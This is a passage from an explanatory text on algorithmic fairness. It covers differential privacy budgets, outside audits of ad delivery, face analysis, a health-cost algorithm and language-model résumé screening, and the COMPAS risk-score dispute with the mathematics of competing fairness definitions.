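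The researcher can still estimate the share p of respondents who have cheated. The expected share of "yes" answers is q = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 2q − 1/2. If 400 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate is 30%. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in a survey where everyone told the truth, and matching that survey's precision would take between four and five times as many people.

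Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the same person answers twice, flipping new coins each time, the levels add up to 2 ln 3 and the ratio rises from 3 to 9. An organisation that publishes many statistics about the same people therefore has to keep a running total of these levels, usually called a privacy budget.

Unlike an accident report or an attack on one data set, this guarantee is a theorem that holds for any data and any attacker. It is still uncertain whether a product meets the theorem's conditions and which ε its makers choose. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its devices. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Jun Tang and colleagues examined the software on Apple's computers and found that each item sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the total could reach 16 in a day.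 With an ε of 16, the formula permits a ratio of e^16, or nearly nine million, which guarantees very little privacy.

Even a small ε protects people only from what their own data would reveal. If a study finds that people in a certain postcode often default on loans, a bank can use that finding against a resident who never took part.

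## Outside audits of advertising, face analysis and health care systems

An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour, often by outsiders. Researchers began to use audits in the 2010s because the people with the strongest reason to check a system usually cannot see its code. Auditors can compare a bank's decisions about different people, for example, to find out whether its software treats the residents of one postcode worse than those of another.

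### How an audit works without the code

The method came from studies of human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to companies advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. The résumés were equivalent except that some had names common among Black Americans and others had names common among White Americans. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), résumés with White-associated names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Because only the names differed systematically, Bertrand and Mullainathan could conclude that the names caused the gap without knowing what any recruiter was thinking.

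An auditor of software proceeds in the same way:

1. Create many test users or test cases that are alike except for one attribute, such as sex.
2. Assign that attribute at random.
3. Run every case through the system and record the output, such as an advertisement, a score or a decision.
4. Subtract the average output for one group from the average for the other.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

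An auditor can do the last step with a permutation test. If sex made no difference to the output, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give a difference as large as the observed one. The auditor shuffles the labels many thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least that large. A very small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the observed difference.

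A well-run audit of this kind shows that the attribute changed the output for those test cases at that time, but not which part of the system was responsible.

### Arrest advertisements and Black-associated names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record for her. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined whether such advertisements appeared more often beside names associated with Black people.

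She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mainly to Black or White babies. She then found 2,184 full names online belonging to real people with those first names. The names appeared to be a good guide to race, since 88% of the pictures for Black-associated names showed Black people and 96% of those for White-associated names showed White people. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google also supplied advertisements.

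| Website | Instant Checkmate ads suggesting an arrest, Black-associated names | The same, White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

The wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for the name. On Google there was also a larger gap in how often the company's advertisements appeared. They appeared 366 times for 835 Black-associated names and 66 times for 1,349 White-associated ones.

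As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators look more closely if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's. Sweeney applied this rule to neutral advertisements, which did not suggest an arrest. On Reuters, 40% of the advertisements for Black-associated names were neutral, compared with 52% for White-associated names, a ratio of 77%. On Google, the ratio was 40%. Neither company had broken the rule, because it covers hiring.

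Sweeney calculated that chance would produce a gap like the one on Reuters less than once in a thousand times. This probably overstates the certainty, because her test treated every advertisement as independent when the results clustered by first name. Dustin, a White-associated name, drew an arrest advertisement 81% of the time, while three quarters of the advertisements for Imani, a Black-associated name, were neutral. With about 60 first names in the study, a few unusual ones could shift the totals. Still, the gap ran in the same direction on both sites, and among both the professionals and the social media users in her sample.

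Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, readers' clicks could have produced the gap. An advertiser could give Google several texts for one search, and Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever got more clicks. If readers clicked on "Arrested?" a little more often beside DeShawn than beside Jill, the system would gradually show it more often to people searching for DeShawn, without anyone at either company deciding that it should. Sweeney raised this as one possibility among several. She did not have Google's click records, which could have shown whether clicks caused the gap.

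Auditors also took legal risks. Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

### Job advertisements for simulated men and women

Sweeney had to notice for herself that the word "arrest" mattered. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) automated that step with a program called AdFisher, described in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. In May 2014 it ran 1,000 simulated users, each in its own browser. AdFisher set half the users to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page, where people could see and edit what the company had inferred about them. They all then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected the advertisements that Google showed on the *Times of India* site.

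AdFisher trained a learning algorithm on the advertisements that 900 of the users had received. The algorithm then predicted the sex of the other 100 from their advertisements alone and was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because advertisements change from hour to hour, AdFisher ran the users in batches of ten and shuffled the sex labels only within each batch. After a million shuffles and a correction for the number of experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005.

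The algorithm also identified which advertisements best distinguished men from women. The two that most strongly indicated a male user were from a coaching service for executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women.

When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, those advertisements appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to men, but that was too few for a statistically significant result. Of five experiments on sex, only the one in May found a significant difference. The May result is good evidence about one advertiser's campaign in one month, and the researchers did not present it as typical of Google.

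Datta and colleagues also could not tell who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, which Google's policies allowed. Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for ad space shown to women. Datta and colleagues thought it more likely that Google had lost control of a huge automated system than that it had broken its own policies. They still called the result discrimination because, whatever the cause, women received less encouragement to seek well-paid work.

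A less famous result from the same project was more robust. AdFisher sent 500 simulated users to websites about substance abuse. They later saw 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, while a control group saw none. Three variations on the experiment in July also found a significant difference. The centre had probably paid to show advertisements to people who had visited its website, a practice called remarketing, which Google said it prohibited when it relied on health information. Google's Ad Settings page was supposed to make its advertising transparent, but it listed no interests for these users, even though their visits to sensitive websites were affecting the advertisements they saw.

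### Gender Shades

An auditor can check whether software correctly labels a face as male or female, but not whether an advertising system shows a person the right advertisement. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, became interested in face-labeling software after a face detector failed to find her face until she put on a white mask, as she explains on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two sets of photographs that developers used to measure accuracy. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of the other. Overall accuracy on such a set can hide a high error rate for a small group. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the pictures and a product gets 34.7% of them wrong, those mistakes add only about 1.7 percentage points to its overall error rate (0.05 × 34.7).

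They therefore built a more balanced set of photos, showing 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. With help from a dermatologic surgeon, Buolamwini classified their skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of sunburn. The researchers then used the photos to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

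All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, according to MIT News. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%.

This design differs from the résumé studies because two photographs of real people never differ in skin colour alone. Most of the darker-skinned politicians came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned ones from Nordic parliaments, so lighting, cameras and hairstyles may have differed too. Buolamwini and Gebru considered that poorly lit pictures might explain some of the errors. The errors matter to anyone who buys the product, whatever their source. But the percentages come from official portraits of politicians, and could be quite different for security camera footage or holiday snapshots.

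The companies received the results in December 2017. IBM replied that it had been working on a more accurate version for nine months, using different training data, and would release it within weeks. Microsoft wrote that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Megvii, the maker of Face++, had not replied by February 2018, when the results became public. According to MIT Media Lab, Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, so darker skin alone does not explain its failures.

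### Whether publicity made the companies improve

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. By then, all three companies from the first audit had released new versions of their systems.

| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
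| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies that the first audit named had cut these errors by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Kairos and Amazon still had error rates like those that had embarrassed the others, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. It is tempting to conclude that being named in public caused the improvement. To estimate that effect, one would need to calculate

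effect of being named = change at the named companies − change at the others.

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the last term is unknown. Amazon might have improved from 50% to 31% without any publicity, or not improved at all. Even with 2017 figures for both, a comparison of three companies with two would be unreliable, because the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name.

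The timing is some evidence that the audit prompted the updates. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after 189 and 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced the updates. But if IBM's account is accurate, its work began months before it had heard of the audit. The systems had also made the most errors on darker-skinned women and almost none on lighter-skinned men, so any general gain in accuracy would have helped darker-skinned women most.

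The audit most likely made an existing problem more urgent and showed the companies where to look. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The evidence that the audit helped is strongest for Microsoft, which cited the audit and nearly eliminated the errors, and weakest for IBM.

It is also somewhat unclear what improved. The companies did not have the photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble them, and a developer could tune a product to do well on pictures of politicians without helping anyone else. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini, who counted every answer, found an error rate of 17%.

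Efforts to reduce bias could also conflict with privacy. To obtain more varied training pictures, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in face-recognition data. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the parliamentary photographs from the original audit because European data-protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It released the products' original answers instead, so outsiders can check the calculations but cannot easily run the same pictures through a new product.

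### Amazon's reply

Amazon publicly disputed the second audit. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud business, made four main objections. He said the researchers had not reported a confidence threshold and had used a version of Rekognition that Amazon had since updated. They had also tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, rather than facial recognition, which police use to look for a match between faces. Amazon's own test, he added, had found no significant difference in accuracy on more than 12,000 pictures of men and women from six ethnic groups.

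Wood was right to distinguish face analysis from face recognition. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still match her correctly to her passport photograph, so an error rate of 31.4% does not directly measure how often the police would stop the wrong person. His other objections are weaker. Customers in August were using the software as it was before the November update. He recommended the 99% threshold for police searches, not for labelling a face male or female. His test grouped people by ethnicity, and a category such as Hispanic or South Asian includes a wide range of skin colours. He also published neither the pictures nor the accuracy for each group, so nobody outside Amazon could check the result.

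Other researchers supported the auditors in an open letter. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reports that the signatories worked at universities and at companies including Google, Microsoft and Intel, and that one had been a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. According to DevClass, they answered Wood's best point by saying that the auditors had wanted to show the need for testing by sex and skin type together, and had not claimed to measure the accuracy of facial recognition.

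Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, a majority of the industry. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for White faces, depending on the algorithm. Wood was right that the 2018 audit had not measured recognition, but much of the industry's recognition software had a similar problem. The NIST results do not settle whether Amazon's system had it too. Wood wrote that the system could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere.

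### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the people who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They compared real patients' scores with medical records that indicated how ill they were. Among people with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker.

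The software did not use race. The bias came from what its makers had chosen to predict. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how:

1. The hospital wants to rank patients by medical need, but no database records need as a single number. Insurers do record exactly what each patient costs, so the developers train the model to predict next year's cost.
2. A White patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions. The White patient sees doctors regularly and costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year.
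3. The Black patient has more trouble getting care. She skips some appointments and tests, and costs $1,500 per condition, or $6,000.
4. The model looks at past visits, prescriptions and bills. It correctly predicts $8,000 for him and $6,000 for her.
5. The hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $7,000. He gets a place and she does not. She would need a fifth condition to qualify.

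Better predictions would not solve this, because the model in the example already predicts cost perfectly. Statisticians call the problem label bias. It occurs when the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, its label, differs from the real aim in a way that disadvantages one group. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health algorithm as a well-known case and attributes the gap to unequal access to care, which makes White people more likely to seek treatment than equally sick people from racial minorities.

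An audit modelled on résumé studies would have missed the bias, because changing only a patient's race would not have changed the score. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could also have judged the software fair. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill patients were. The result of any such audit depends on which measure the auditor chooses, and the same problem arose in the dispute over COMPAS, the court risk score that ProPublica had criticised in 2016.

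Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

Unlike Amazon, the manufacturer confirmed the bias, after repeating the analysis on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%. Both figures describe bias in the scores, not whether more Black patients then received extra care.

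*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check largely resolves this concern for its own product. It does not show how many other hospital systems have the same fault, though any that predicts cost to identify illness should be suspected of it.

### Language models that screen job applicants

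Auditors have since tested for hiring bias again, this time with language models in place of recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran a version of the paired-résumé test on 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. Only one model favoured White-associated names. Where other models showed significant gaps, they favoured Black-associated names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Models that favoured Black-associated names also tended to favour women, and the one that favoured White-associated names also favoured men.

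These gaps are smaller than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, and most favor Black applicants. Favoring them over equally qualified White applicants is also unjustified, so the results don't prove that the models are fair. With tens of thousands of pairs, a test can detect gaps too small to matter much to any one applicant, but a three-point gap would affect many people if large employers all used the same model.

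Other audits had different results, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. One, with more than 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded White and female. Another found that models gave the least favourable advice when a name suggested a Black woman. A third found that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt.

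The audits themselves may be part of the explanation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only by name. They registered 36 comparisons in advance, which prevents researchers from reporting only the striking ones. They also corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, 36 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about an 84% chance (1 − 0.95³⁶) of producing at least one false alarm. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was significant.

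Asking the model to rank applications rather than rate them did change the results, about as much as changing the applicants' names. A plausible reason is that a model can give two applicants the same rating, but when it must rank them, even a trivial preference can decide which comes first. An audit that uses ratings may therefore reveal little about the results an employer would get by asking for a ranked shortlist. This is a practical problem for laws that require audits of hiring software, as New York City's has since 2023.

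Applications also contain clues to demographic identity other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews other studies in which language models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and nine models could infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés without identifying details. Employers who delete names before screening may find that the rest of the application still reveals who applicants are, as Netflix found with its ratings data.

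## The COMPAS dispute and the mathematics of fairness

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, looked at the same scores and outcomes and concluded that it was not. Within months, researchers proved that both sides' calculations could be correct, because the two sides were using definitions of fairness that usually conflict.

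### ProPublica's analysis

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The program does not use race. Its questionnaire has 137 items, but Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the answers do not affect the risk score. The company has not published its formula.

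In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the COMPAS software was biased against Black people. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. They then matched these people to court records by name and birth date. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

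The reporters counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They meant to include only people they could follow for two full years, but some of the 7,214 people in their sample had shorter records. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies took more interest in these scores than in low ones.

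| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had rated higher risk, was 44.85% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% for White defendants (349 of 1,488). Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it had rated low risk, was higher for White defendants (47.72%) than for Black defendants (27.99%).

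### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that a higher-risk rating meant a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Among defendants with that rating, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of White defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* attributes the finding of bias to statistical errors, including misuse of the error rates.

The two sides divided the same number by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who made up 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend (the false positive rate ProPublica reported) and 37% of the Black defendants the program flagged. For White defendants, the corresponding shares were 23% and 41%. A judge deciding how far to trust a rating needs the share of flagged people who reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

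Three criminal justice researchers sided with Northpointe. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data and found that Black and White defendants at the same risk level were rearrested at similar rates: 35% and 29% at low risk, 56% and 53% at medium, and 75% and 73% at high. They also objected that Northpointe had developed the scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which used the scores before trial, as to ProPublica.

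Another objection was that ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low. When the reporters repeated the test counting only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the relative gap grew.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also relied on the finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher-risk score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adjusting for later arrests does not adjust for a defendant's risk when scored. Two people may both avoid arrest for two years even though one was much more likely to be arrested. The reporters also had less information about each defendant than the COMPAS questionnaire had recorded.

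### Three definitions of fairness

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave precise definitions of what the two sides were measuring:

- Calibration: among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in each group.
- Predictive parity: among people whose scores are above a chosen cutoff, the same share reoffend in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
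- Error rate balance: the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

COMPAS was roughly calibrated. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) reports that among defendants who scored seven, 60% of White and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that COMPAS also came close to predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica had used and at every higher one, but failed error rate balance at all of them.

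Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If one group's flagged members mostly scored five or six and the other's mostly scored nine or ten, a larger share of the second group's flagged members would reoffend, even if each score corresponded to the same risk in both groups. In Broward County, White defendants' scores clustered at the low end and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, which may partly explain why flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often (63%) than flagged White defendants (59%).

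### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova connected these quantities with one equation. In a group of N people, p is the base rate (the share who reoffend), FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

1. In this group, pN people reoffend. The program misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR).
2. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the program wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of them.
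3. Of all the people it flags, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not. So the number of wrong flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of correct ones.
4. Putting these together gives (1 − p)N × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × pN(1 − FNR).

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any yes-or-no rating, whether a program or a judge produces it. ProPublica's table gives

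Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 0.45

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 0.23.

The first factor is the odds of reoffending, which were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants (a base rate of 51%) and 966 to 1,488 for White defendants (39%).

Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 0.63 and a false negative rate of 0.28 for both groups. The second and third factors would then be the same for both, with a product of 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 ≈ 0.423. The false positive rate would be 1.059 × 0.423, or about 45%, for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.423, or about 27%, for White defendants. The gap would shrink only from 21 percentage points to 17. When base rates differ, an imperfect program that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

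The same equation reveals a mistake in ProPublica's defence. The reporters had calculated likelihood ratios, (1 − FNR)/FPR, of 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. They took this to mean that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, although their own table shows the opposite. Rearranging the equation gives

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

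The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher-risk rating should raise the estimated odds of reoffending. The rating raises the odds more for White defendants, but from a lower starting point, and the final odds are 1.45 for White defendants and 1.70 for Black defendants.

### The price of equal error rates

A designer can still choose which quantity to leave unequal. For example, the designer could keep the PPV equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that the program would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%.

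Another option is to give up predictive parity and equalise both error rates. Chouldechova tried this with the Broward data. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, higher-risk ratings were still correct for 59% of White defendants, but the share correct for Black defendants rose from 63% to 69%. The simplest way to do this is to require a higher score for a Black defendant than for a White defendant before rating them higher risk.

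If COMPAS had the same error rates for Black defendants as for White defendants, it would wrongly flag about 384 fewer Black defendants (421 instead of 805) but rate about 375 more Black reoffenders low risk (907 instead of 532). Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against a new offence. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a wrong flag. By those estimates, the change looks bad, but they include a judgement about how much a person's liberty is worth.

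Corbett-Davies and colleagues opposed making this trade on principle, arguing that a score of seven should mean the same for everyone. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who with two colleagues had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination, told ProPublica that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Both arguments have merit. A court that adopted separate cutoffs would also be classifying defendants by race, which American constitutional law rarely allows governments to do.

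### The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Chouldechova's equation covers ratings that are either high or low. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Kleinberg had first hoped to repair COMPAS by lowering its false positives without making it less predictive. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. The theorem concerns three conditions:

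- Among the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, 60% reoffend. This is a stricter form of calibration.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if the method can predict perfectly who will reoffend. If base rates are equal, a method can trivially meet them by giving everyone the base rate as their score. If prediction is perfect, everyone gets a score of 0 or 1 and there are no errors to distribute between the groups.

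The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so a group with base rate p has an average score of p. Therefore

(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If risk scores are calibrated, reoffenders and non-reoffenders can each have the same average score in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and every non-reoffender scoring 0. At the base rates in ProPublica's table, if reoffenders in both groups average 0.6, Black defendants who do not reoffend must average 0.42 and their White counterparts 0.26.

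Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to a human judge who estimates probabilities.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the violations must be. They considered scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and proved that

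weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × group gap.

Miscalibration is the difference in reoffending between members of the two groups who have the same score. Imbalance is the difference in average score between members who had the same outcome. The group gap is one group's share of the reoffenders minus its share of everyone else. In ProPublica's table, counting only Black and White defendants, these shares are 66% and 55%, and the gap calculated from the unrounded shares is about 12 percentage points. Halving the mean squared error halves the total on the left. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. The total is a poor summary on its own because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

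### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar 2021, first circulated in 2020) showed that calibration and equal error rates can sometimes go together, if the score is calibrated and only the high or low rating based on it has to have equal error rates. Many people had taken the earlier results to mean that the two never can.

Suppose again, using the Broward figures, that the program has the same error rates for Black and White defendants. About 70% of the Black defendants it flags will reoffend, as will 40% of those it does not flag. For White defendants, the shares are 59% and 29%. If the program reports these percentages as its scores, each score will match the share of defendants with that score who reoffend. A court that treats anyone above 54% as higher risk will then flag the same people the program flagged, so the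 error rates will still be equal.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the average scores still differ. In the example, Black reoffenders average about 56% and White reoffenders 45%. Predictive parity also fails, because 70% of the people flagged as high risk in one group reoffend, compared with 59% in the other. The method works only if the court's cutoff falls between both groups' lower scores and both groups' higher scores, which is easier to arrange when the program has more informative data.

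Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version of this procedure to COMPAS, with a cutoff of 54%, and eliminated the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Their result disproves the claim that calibration made COMPAS's unequal error rates inevitable. However, the procedure changes some scores at random. It also adjusts each group's scores separately, so a court using it would have to accept a program that treats race as an input.

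Other researchers have questioned whether base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their conduct in response to the rule, and finds that predictive parity and error rate balance can then both hold. By Chouldechova's equation, this is possible only if the change in conduct equalises the base rates or prediction is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, so adding more definitions would not settle the matter.

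### The error in ProPublica's data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the data that both sides had used. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if the county had scored them by April 2014. The reporters correctly dropped people scored later who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

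| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, White defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, White defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, White defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, White defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

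The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates hardly changed, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the rest.

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after its mistake is corrected. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence, since the difference in PPV grows from four points to six, and a higher-risk rating is wrong about half the time. The base rates still differ, so the mathematical conflict remains. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the error when they reanalysed the data.

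### Arrests as a measure of crime

Even with the dates corrected, the data have a more serious problem because they record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova pointed out that, according to the FBI, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people labeled "did not reoffend" may have reoffended without being caught.

This matters more if police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 500 commit a new crime, and police arrest 80% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The records will show base rates of 40% and 30%, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. A program that predicts arrests accurately will give the first group higher scores on average. Chouldechova's equation would still hold for these records, but the difference in base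 rates would come entirely from policing, which is the same kind of label bias as in the health algorithm.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Broward County. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police find by looking for them. For violent crime, the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe, but the study found that the likelihood of arrest still varied with the offender's race. ProPublica's main analysis combined all these kinds of offence.

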